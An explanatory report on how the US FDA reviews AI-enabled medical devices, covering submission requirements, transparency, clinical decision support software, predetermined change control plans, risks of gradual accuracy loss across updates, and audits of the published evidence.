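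The draft guidance would not be binding even if finalized, because "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation. But the FDA based the recommendations partly on its experience reviewing AI-enabled devices, so companies can treat the draft as a fair guide to what reviewers will ask.

For each model in a device, the FDA wants a description of the inputs and outputs, the architecture, the features, the parameters and the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training). It also wants a description of the training, including the settings, how engineers chose the threshold, and the source of any model already trained on other data. The description should be detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model".

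That standard is demanding, but it covers only how the company built the model. A practitioner who followed the description would produce a second network as opaque as the original. If the training data contained a shortcut, the copy would probably learn it too.

The requests about data are longer. A company should name the hospitals that supplied the cases, give the dates, and explain how it cleaned the data. It should also say who labeled the cases, what instructions they had, and how much they disagreed. It should show that the developers had no access to the test data and that the patients in it resemble those who will use the device.

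The FDA generally wants test cases to come from different sites than the training cases, and it suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. ContaCT's accuracy figures came from two sites and OsteoDetect's standalone test used one, so both fell short of that suggestion.

Companies should also submit a risk management file, which lists what could go wrong and what they have done about it. The FDA wants the file to cover the risk that someone misreads the device's output or doesn't realize that the device performs worse on one subtype of a disease. A separate part of the submission covers security attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. It should include the results of attempts to break into the system and to crash it with malformed inputs.

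### Data as a substitute for mechanism

The FDA explains its interest in data by writing that, in an AI-enabled device, "the model is part of the mechanism of action", a term that regulators normally use for the way a drug produces its effect in the body. The FDA concludes that it needs a clear explanation of how the company collected, processed and used its data, rather than an explanation of the mechanism itself.

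This makes sense because a model's behavior depends heavily on its data. The FDA's example is a set of skin photographs in which the melanomas appear next to a ruler. A model could use the ruler as a shortcut, like the marker on the portable X-rays, and a reviewer who knows how the photographs were taken can suspect this without examining the network.

The method works only if someone notices the shortcut, and some shortcuts, such as a pattern of noise from one brand of scanner, are much harder to see than a ruler. The FDA acknowledges that such shortcuts are especially hard to find when the test data contain the same pattern as the training data. It also says that people may not be able to understand the variables a complex model relies on.

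The draft also acknowledges that users may be unable to verify a device's recommendations for themselves. They can follow a simple decision tree, the FDA writes, but it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network fully, "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights". The agency expects verification to be harder when users have little training or must act urgently, and when the model has no evident biological basis or changes with updates.

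The FDA's remedy is more testing, rather than keeping deep networks off the market. Manufacturers should test whether users can find the important information about a device, understand it and apply it in real clinical decisions.

The FDA is also wary of tools that explain a model's output. Many imaging products can display a heatmap, which colors the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. The FDA accepts that such tools can increase users' confidence in a model, but warns that they could also "significantly mislead users" if the company has not designed and validated them well. So the FDA wants manufacturers that offer an explanation to provide performance evidence for it too. This seems right, because a convincing heatmap over the wrong answer could be worse than none. Whether explanations help clinicians is a separate empirical question.

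### What users and the public learn

The draft has different recommendations for the submission, which only the FDA sees; the labeling, which goes to users; and the summary, which the FDA publishes after authorization.

| Information | Submission to the FDA | Labeling for users | Public summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the model | Enough detail to build an equivalent | High-level description | Class of model, such as a convolutional neural network |
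| Training data | Sites, dates, cleaning, labeling and division into subsets | Sources, sites, size, demographics and reference standard | Size, source and demographics |
| Test data | The same, with proof of separation from development | Sources, sites, size, study design and reference standard | Size, source, demographics and how the company kept them separate |
| Weaknesses | Full risk management file | All known limitations | Limitations of the model |
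| How the trained model reaches an output | No request | No request | No request |

The last row needs a small qualification, because the submission's description of a simple model's features may come close to an explanation if engineers chose those features by hand. A deep network learns its own features during training, and the engineers may not know what they are.

Companies can leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. They can organize the rest as a model card, a short standardized description of a model, but the FDA does not require one.

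The draft includes a sample summary for an invented product that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". Readers learn that the model is a convolutional neural network, it analyzes ten seconds of recording, and the company trained it on data from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks. The reference standard was an ultrasound measurement of heart wall thickness. Sensitivity is 87%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 56%.

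The summary also gives the share of sick patients in the development data, 20%. A clinic where only 2% of patients have Disease X can therefore work out that about 9% of its positive results would be right, rather than 56%. Many real summaries give much less information than this.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the public summaries of 168 devices that the agency authorized in 2024. Fewer than one in five summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Only 15.5% reported the patients' race or ethnicity, although demographic reporting was better than in the past. Some summaries may lack accuracy figures because sensitivity and specificity mean little for a scanner whose AI only cleans up the image, but that reason does not apply to a program that detects disease.

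A public summary with little detail does not prove that the company's testing was weak. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often make this inference when the evidence shows only that outsiders can't see the validation. For example, the FDA knew the performance goals that it redacted from ContaCT's public summary. The distinction is fair to the FDA, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between two products without seeing the tests of either.

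Longer summaries might not solve the problem. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess a device.

### Transparency without explanation

In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Most concern sound engineering, such as using representative data, keeping training and test sets apart, and monitoring models after release. Two concern the people who use a device. Manufacturers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, and should give users clear, essential information. An international forum of device regulators issued its own final version of the ten principles in January 2025,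 according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance*.

The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), which the three agencies issued together that June, expands on the advice about users. It defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clear to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached an output or the basis for a decision. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain this logic in a way that a person can understand.

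Under these definitions, transparency depends on what a manufacturer communicates and doesn't require that anyone understand how the model works. A manufacturer can be very transparent about an inscrutable network if it is candid about the training data, the test results and the known failures. A manufacturer that tells its customers nothing about its model isn't transparent, even if the model is simple and readable.

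The agencies organize their advice around who needs information, why, what they need, and where, when and how they should get it. The audience includes the clinicians, patients and caregivers who use a device, the patients whose care depends on it, and the administrators and insurers who make decisions about it. The agencies want these people to know what the device is for, where it fits into a clinic's work, how well it performs, which groups of patients are poorly represented in the data, and in what circumstances it is known to fail.

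People need different information at different times. A hospital may want a detailed account of a device before buying it, while a clinician may need an on-screen warning just before a risky step or when an unusual input arrives. Manufacturers should tell both about updates. The agencies recommend preparing this information through human-centered design, in which a company studies its users and their working conditions, orders the information by importance, and checks that people understand it. The language can be plain or, for some specialists, technical.

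The advice about logic is weaker. The agencies call it valuable to explain how a device reaches its output "when this information is available and easily understood". Manufacturers can therefore leave out the explanation if nobody knows how the model works, or if their engineers have a partial account that is hard to follow. The agencies don't ask manufacturers to make the logic available, for example by choosing a simpler model or by studying the finished one.

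The agencies do see benefits in knowing a device's logic. Clinicians could use it to judge an output critically when deciding on a patient's care, and knowing how a device works can help people identify bias. A firm requirement to disclose the logic would presumably have caused problems for many existing products. The agencies offer all their transparency principles only as "considerations", so a manufacturer can ignore them without breaking a rule.

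### When an explanation keeps software out of review

An explanation has legal force under the exclusion for clinical decision support software in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the device law. To qualify, a program must meet all four criteria below. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the wording of the first, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* summarizes the others.

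1. The maker does not intend the program to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. The program displays, analyzes or prints medical information, whether about a patient or more general.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
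4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Image-analysis products such as IDx-DR fail criterion 1, so the exclusion matters mainly for programs that work from medical records, such as one that recommends a drug based on a patient's diagnoses and test results.

The FDA interprets the criteria in guidance, which it issued in 2022 and replaced on January 6, 2026. The FDA's summary page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), notes that existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. A program that advises patients therefore can't use the exclusion, even if its advice is well explained and easy to check.

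Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that, to meet criterion 4, a program should give the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and other knowns and unknowns that bear on the decision. These disclosures provide much less than a mechanistic understanding of the program. A doctor can check whether a drug suits a patient's kidney function without knowing every computation that led the program to suggest it.

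It is less clear whether a neural network could qualify by listing the facts that most influenced its recommendation. If the list didn't accurately reflect the network's computation, the doctor would be reviewing a basis that the program had not really used. The new guidance doesn't address this directly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI. The paper also calls it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without asking for public comment.

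Under the 2022 guidance, a program had to offer the clinician more than one option to qualify for the exclusion. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, the FDA still considers a program that gives a single recommendation to be a device. But it will now use enforcement discretion, choosing not to apply the device rules, if the program meets the other three criteria and its recommendation is the only clinically plausible option for that patient.

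The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed criterion 3. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now places this limit under criterion 4, because it thinks a clinician can't independently review the basis of such a recommendation. The result for manufacturers is the same, and Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical. But the new reasoning makes more sense, because a clinician who has no time to read an explanation can't use it to check the software's advice, however clear it is.

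Suppose two companies sell programs that read patients' records and recommend for or against a blood thinner when the doctor has plenty of time to decide. One program applies published treatment rules and shows the doctor which rule it used and which facts about the patient triggered it. The other is a neural network that gives only its recommendation. The rule-based program probably qualifies for the exclusion, in which case its maker does not have to send the FDA evidence that the advice is accurate. The network is a device, so its maker has to seek FDA authorization, probably with a study of how often its recommendations are right. If the results are good enough, the FDA can authorize the network even though nobody can explain why it recommends the drug for one patient and not for another.

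## Locked algorithms and changes authorized in advance

A good test result for the blood-thinner network would apply only to the version the company tested. If the company retrains the network on more patients, most of its parameters change, and its answers may change too. An engineer can often work out what a change to ordinary software could affect by looking at the lines that changed, but nobody can do that with a few million retrained parameters. Even an identical score would not show that the old and new versions behave the same way. A retrained version of the imaginary lung device might again flag 45 of the 50 sick patients but miss five different people.

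The FDA therefore began by authorizing locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input and do not change in use. A company can still replace a locked model with a newer one, but each version stays as the company tested it. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from patient data during use. After a few months, two hospitals that bought the same adaptive product could be using different models, neither of which anyone had tested. The FDA had not authorized any fully adaptive algorithm by April 2019, according to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019). In December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the market as locked.

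A locked model does not learn from the data its maker collects after the device goes on sale, though that data can cover far more patients, and more typical ones, than the data available during development. The model can also become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and the mix of patients changes.

The maker can retrain the model, but it generally has to ask the FDA to authorize the new version if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The review typically takes months, on top of the time needed to prepare the application. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* argues that the time and expense made updates infrequent and kept obsolete systems in use for too long.

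### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019, the FDA suggested a way around this problem in a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A manufacturer would describe in its original application the changes it planned and how it would make and test them. If the FDA accepted both, the manufacturer could make the changes without returning for permission. Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) notes that the agency acknowledged it might need new legal authority to implement the proposal fully.

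The FDA first authorized a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in February 2020, for Caption Guidance, software that coaches medical staff through taking ultrasound images of the heart. Congress did not give the FDA the authority to do this until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law. Under that section, a change that would normally need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval does not need one if it is consistent with a PCCP that the FDA has authorized.

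Section 515C also requires a competitor that cites the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. Companies don't need to have a plan, and the guidance on writing one isn't binding. But a company that departs from its own authorized plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the FDA can seize.

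### The parts of a plan

**The description of modifications** lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The description should also state how often the company expects to make updates, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version.

**The modification protocol** sets out how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

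- *Data management* covers where new cases will come from, how experts will determine the right answers, and how the company will keep test cases away from its developers.
- *Retraining* covers which parts of the model may change and what will trigger a new round of training, such as a certain amount of new data.
- *Performance evaluation* covers the study design, the statistical tests and the scores that a new version must reach. The company should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one.
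- *Update procedures* cover how the company will release the new version, inform users, monitor its performance and, if necessary, return to the old one.

**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, and then of all the changes together.

If a new version misses its required scores, the company should record the failure and not release it. The final guidance lets the company test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) identifies this exception as an addition to the 2023 draft. Retesting is sensible if someone loaded the wrong files, but a company that looks for an excuse after every failure gives itself extra chances to pass by luck.

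The FDA reviews the plan but does not ordinarily review the results before release. The company scores its own test and keeps the records. If the company later applies to the FDA about another change, the agency needs a summary of the earlier updates but does not intend to review their adequacy again.

### Which changes fit

A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, support for new equipment that produces the same kind of input, and a limited addition of new inputs, such as the patient's age. It can also cover better performance in a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA authorized the device. The device must keep its intended use. These hypothetical examples come from the FDA:

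| Device | Change that fits its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | A claim that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
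| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs, even with the same accuracy |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining at particular sites for patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the alarm example, the company retrains the model for one purpose and finds that the model has gained another ability. The plan contains no method for testing that ability, so the company has to go back to the FDA even if the ability is real and useful.

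The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, and it suggests that companies limit how far these updates can go. In practice, this may not allow much continuous learning. King & Spalding note that the company must still verify and validate the entire device after each modification, which is hard for a model that changes every day. A plan also depends on the manufacturer controlling when its model changes, and a manufacturer that builds its device on another company's general-purpose model may not have that control.

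The FDA allows site-specific updates if the plan explains which local conditions justify them. Testing them could take many patients. If 20 hospitals each had their own version, and each version needed 175 sick patients, as in the earlier sample-size example, the company would need 3,500.

### A hypothetical update for a new camera

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs from one tabletop camera. The FDA has authorized a plan that lets the company retrain the program for other tabletop cameras that meet a minimum resolution and field of view. The disease, the patients and the clinics stay the same, and every customer gets the same update. According to the impact assessment, the main risk is that training on the new camera's pictures could make the program worse at reading the old camera's pictures.

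For each attempt, the protocol requires 1,000 new test patients, 200 of them with the disease, from three clinics that supplied no training images. Staff photograph every patient with both cameras. Specialists use a more thorough examination to determine who has the disease, without seeing the program's output. The new version must pass all three tests in the table, which use 95% confidence intervals.

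| Requirement | First attempt | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New camera: sensitivity above 80% | 83.0% (77.2% to 87.6%), fails | 90.0% (85.1% to 93.4%), passes |
| New camera: specificity above 85% | 91.0% (88.8% to 92.8%), passes | 90.0% (87.7% to 91.9%), passes |
| Old camera: sensitivity less than 5 points below the original version's | No difference (−2.8 to +2.8 points), passes | 0.5 points lower (−3.4 to +2.4 points), passes |

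On the first attempt, the program catches 166 of the 200 sick patients with the new camera. That is above 80%, but the interval extends below that threshold, so the company records a failure and releases nothing. Its engineers notice that the new camera's pictures are darker at the edges, and they add more pictures like these to the training data. The second version catches 180 of 200 sick patients in a fresh test group. The company updates the labeling, tells its customers and releases the program without a new submission.

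The engineers may be wrong that the dark edges made the first version fail, but the plan requires only that the second version pass the test.

The company could not have made the first version pass by lowering the sensitivity goal to 75%, because it would no longer have been following its plan. It also could not use the plan to add a handheld camera that shows less of the retina than the specified minimum.

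### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had plans, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* has the newest count, which runs through April 2026. It found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, about 4% of the 870 distinct radiology devices on the FDA's list. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use is growing. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining, though the confidential plans may.

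Dabek and colleagues conclude that manufacturers face barriers that no one has yet identified. One possible barrier is that, before selling the first version, a company has to know what it will want to change and how it will test the change. A company that expects to make one large update may find it easier to apply again for that update.

### A real update, tested on the same patients

Fibresolve, from IMVARIA, analyzes chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company developed a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the first. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra et al., 2026) compares the two versions. The second differs substantially from the first because it adds another neural network of a different type, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

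The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original validation study, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, a difference of three patients in each case. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the new one was right about eight. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

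The plan required the new version to meet the original study's accuracy goals and show that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by ten points or more, but it didn't require an improvement. The new version passed easily. But ten points is a generous margin for a device that detects only 41% of cases, because a ten-point loss in sensitivity would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now catches.

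Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, because neither version gets an easier group. It is also much cheaper than a new clinical study, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues emphasize. The training data did not include these patients, but the company already knew how the first version had performed on them, and the researchers acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation.

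The danger grows each time a company reuses test data, because it can end up with a model that suits the test patients better than patients in general. The FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this, but it does not forbid reuse. The safest protection is to test every attempt on new patients, as in the camera example. The company can still run both versions on the same new group.

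### Small losses over many updates

When a company plans changes in advance, the FDA can rely on a test fixed beforehand instead of trusting a model that nobody can inspect. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examine what happens when a company uses such a test repeatedly. They judge every update only by its performance, whether the model is simple or a neural network, and compare this to approving a drug whose biological mechanism is not fully understood.

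Repeated updates can lead to "bio-creep", a term from drug research. If each new product only has to be nearly as good as the last, small losses can add up. In one simulation, an update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and made the other no more than five points worse. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so two accepted updates in a row would leave both measures 1.25 points lower.

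With enough test patients, every such update can pass if the company compares it only with the previous version. But every two updates lower both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 percentage points, so a device that started with 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have 75.5% and 77.5% after 20 updates. Comparing each update with the original device would expose the problem at the second update.

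But comparing updates only with the original version can also fail. In another simulation, updates improved for a time and then alternately declined and recovered. The rule that used only this comparison performed worst because it allowed the device to lose nearly all its gains.

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, which avoids the simplest form of creep but can miss a decline from a later peak. Suppose sensitivity starts at 80%, climbs to 90% over several updates, and then falls to 87%, 84% and 81%. With a five-point margin, each of the last three versions passes both comparisons, because it is only three points below its predecessor and still better than the original. Only a comparison with the best earlier version would reveal the decline.

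A second problem is that an unacceptable update can pass by luck. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update and a company proposes 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

Feng and colleagues propose a remedy for both problems. The company compares each update with every version it has previously approved, using newly collected data, and works within an error budget that limits the expected number of bad approvals over a set period. Each test uses part of the budget, which the company gets back once the test falls outside the period. In the simulations, this approach controlled creep without blocking many good updates. The FDA asks companies to specify their statistical tests and passing scores, but its guidance does not prescribe a margin or an error budget.

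These safeguards work best when the patients and the data stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the standard methods for controlling errors over a series of tests lose their guarantee when the data change. But changing data is one of the main reasons to update a model. A fixed set of test cases can't reveal such changes, because the cases are older at each update. IMVARIA tested its 2026 version of Fibresolve on patient data that registries and trials had collected between 2005 and 2018.

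## What audits of the public record found about the evidence

Since 2021, several groups of researchers have counted the studies reported in hundreds of the FDA's public summaries. They found few, but in most of the audits they couldn't tell whether a company had never done a study or its summary had left it out.

### Trials that measured patients' health

The lowest count comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI-enabled devices they found on the FDA's list and in a radiologists' catalogue on December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register. Twelve devices had results posted there, and 12 had a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Only three devices had a trial whose main purpose was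 to measure patients' health outcomes, such as deaths, strokes or the ability to carry out daily activities.

That definition is strict and would exclude even the IDx-DR trial, because that trial measured accuracy. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, and in three it was a process measure, such as how efficiently staff worked.

The 34 trials also have weaknesses. Industry sponsored 32 of them, about three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Abulibdeh and colleagues call the trials prospective, but their own breakdown lists four as retrospective.

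The researchers took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed registered trials whose numbers companies left out of the summaries. They acknowledge that they may also have missed unregistered and undisclosed studies. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their figures can't show whether companies test AI-enabled devices less thoroughly than other devices.

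### Studies in the FDA's summaries

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had reported any study of clinical performance for 903 devices listed by August 2024. Companies reported a study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that they had done none for 218 (24%). The summaries for the other 180 (20%) didn't mention the subject.

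Of the 505 reported studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomized, and 12 were randomized trials. The summaries gave no design for the other 259.

The 218 devices are the strongest evidence of missing studies in any of these audits, because the companies themselves said there was no study. But some of these devices may not have needed a study. Windecker and colleagues give the example of software that generates work lists and links scans in a hospital's image archive.

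In the same audit, 44% of the devices had summaries that either stated no study had been done or didn't mention one. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article, misreports this as the share of devices whose studies were not public. Nobody outside the FDA and the companies knows how many of the 180 devices whose summaries didn't mention a study had an unpublished one.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the risks as well as the benefits reported for 691 devices authorized up to July 2023. Nearly half of the summaries (323) gave no study design. Six devices had data from a randomized trial, and three had data on patient outcomes. Lin and colleagues counted vital signs as an outcome, so these three devices may not be the three that Abulibdeh and colleagues found.

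Information on risk was even scarcer. Companies reported the results of a safety assessment for 195 devices (28%) and named possible risks to health for only 42 (6%). Just 29 summaries mentioned errors by the algorithm, although any program that looks for disease can miss it.

Some reporting has improved. Among devices authorized in 2021 or later, 19% had an assessment of demographic bias, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. But the share with safety results fell from 37% to 13%, and the share with a peer-reviewed paper fell from 44% to 32%, though there has been less time to publish papers on the newer devices.

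Most radiology products work alongside a clinician, but companies seldom report testing them that way. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found that 56 of 717 radiology devices (8%) had a test with a human in the loop. Such tests matter because clinicians using a program may find far fewer cases than the program does alone, as with OsteoDetect.

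### Earlier audits and how the counting rules matter

*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an earlier audit with similar findings, first published in 2021, which covered 130 devices authorized from 2015 to 2020. Companies had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, including all 54 that the researchers rated as high-risk. Only 41 summaries gave the number of test sites, and 12 of those 41 devices were tested at just one or two sites. Among the summaries that gave the number of patients, the median was 300, the same as Lin and colleagues found in their larger and later group.

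To see how much the choice of test site matters, Wu and colleagues also trained three models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each on data from a different hospital, and tested every model at all three. Each model was substantially less accurate at the other two hospitals than at the one where it was trained. On patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the area under the ROC curve differed between white and Black patients by 0.024 for the model trained there, and by 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. The experiment shows that testing a model only at the hospital where it was trained could miss these problems, but none of the three was an authorized product, so it doesn't show that any device on the market has them.

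In August 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reported that 226 of the 521 devices authorized between 1995 and 2022 had no clinical validation data, according to MedTech Dive. They had looked for published data, and they asked companies to publish more. Health Imaging covered the study under the headline *Nearly half of FDA cleared AI medical devices have not been validated*, as if the lack of published data meant that nobody had tested those devices.

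Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries of 692 devices and found that only 1.9% linked to a scientific paper on safety and effectiveness. Lin and colleagues instead searched databases of medical papers for almost the same devices and found peer-reviewed research on 39% of them. The count of prospective tests in radiology also depends on where researchers look.

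| What the researchers counted | Narrower search | Wider search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices with a published paper | 1.9% of 692, from links in FDA summaries (Muralidharan and colleagues) | 39.4% of 691, from databases of papers (Lin and colleagues) |
| Radiology devices with a prospective test | 0.3% of 1,059, from trial registrations (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | 4.6% of 717, from any description in the summary (Sivakumar and colleagues) |

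So companies almost certainly tested more devices prospectively than the 34 counted as having trials. Even the wider searches found no prospective test or paper for most devices.

Most of the audits start from the FDA's list, so they have the same gaps. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared 119 clearance summaries with the companies' advertising. In 12.6% of cases, the company advertised AI that did not match the clearance.

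### Who the test patients were

Muralidharan and colleagues found that 3.6% of summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the share was about four times as high in summaries for devices authorized in 2024, and that 43.5% of those summaries reported sex.

A hospital also needs to know how accurate a device is for women, which the share of women in a study doesn't show. Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups in 145 of the 505 reported studies and on age subgroups in 117. Lin and colleagues looked specifically for separate performance results for each subgroup. They found results by race or ethnicity for 17 of 691 devices and by skin tone for one.

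The FDA asks companies for subgroup results, so reviewers may have seen many that the public has not. For small groups, those results would still be only rough estimates, because a typical test has about 300 patients.

The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues that the cases in a demographically diverse training set can still closely resemble one another in other ways. A patient with unusual anatomy could then be at risk even if the data include many people of the same age, sex and race. This is a good reason to vary hospitals, scanners and severity of disease as well, but not a reason to omit demographic results.

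### Likeness to a device cleared on likeness

A predicate may itself have reached the market through a 510(k) comparison. Suppose the FDA grants a De Novo request for program A on A's own evidence. It then clears program B as equivalent to A, C as equivalent to B, and D as equivalent to C. The company that makes D has to show how it compares with C, but not with A.

Such chains are normal. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* traces the 510(k) clearances of 2024 to 141 different primary predicates. Of these, 137 had themselves come through 510(k) and four through De Novo. Fifty of the 141 were not on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

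Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 back through the earlier devices on which their clearances relied. More than a third originated from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next, which the researchers consider a safety concern. For example, evidence that an older program measures an organ well is a poor guide to whether a newer one can find a tumor in it.

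The FDA can also group devices by function so broadly that quite different tasks count as one type of device. In an opinion piece, *Is the US 510(k) process robust enough for AI?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health objects that programs that flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays share a product code with programs that flag brain aneurysms on CT scans. The shared code doesn't prove that a company used one kind of program as the predicate for the other.

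Small losses can build up over a chain of predicates, as they can over a series of updates. If each new device were two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, a line that began at 88% sensitivity would be at 78% after five generations. The median predicate in 2024 was 2.2 years old, so this would take about 11 years. A chain of devices from separate companies lacks the safeguard of a comparison with the original device. Windecker and colleagues also point out that even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate.

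In practice the chains are less fragile than they sound, because many applicants submit accuracy tests of their own, and special controls can require such tests for every device of a given type. A company that cites ContaCT may therefore have to show how many blocked arteries its own program finds. None of these audits measured a fall in accuracy along a chain, and Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

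Kim (2026), a law journal article, argues that substantial equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with AI systems. The claim seems too strong when one stroke program is compared with another and both companies have tested against the same kind of reference standard. It is more convincing when the predicate contains no AI or performs a different task, because the comparison then provides little evidence of how often the new model is wrong.

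### The dispute over outcome trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues want evidence in three stages. A company would test its device on diverse stored data before clearance, run a prospective study with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then measure patients' health in a trial with at least 2,000 patients at several centers. They also want the FDA to require companies to register prospective trials for all class II and III AI devices before clearance.

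An outcome trial makes little sense for many of the devices on the FDA's list. About a quarter of the entries are imaging equipment, and Sivakumar and colleagues found that the most common product codes in recent years were for managing and processing medical images. If software makes a scan less grainy, the sensible test is whether doctors can read the scan at least as well as before.

This objection has limits. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* classifies 81 of 104 devices authorized between May 2021 and April 2023 as supporting diagnostic tasks, though these could include products that only prepare an image for a doctor. Even if only one device in 20 needed an outcome trial, that would be about 68 of the 1,357.

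A stronger objection is that medicine has seldom required outcome trials for diagnostic tests. Doctors generally reason, as the FDA did about ContaCT, that an accurate test helps patients if treating the disease helps them. Outcome trials of tests are also extremely inefficient, because only a few patients in the trial can benefit.

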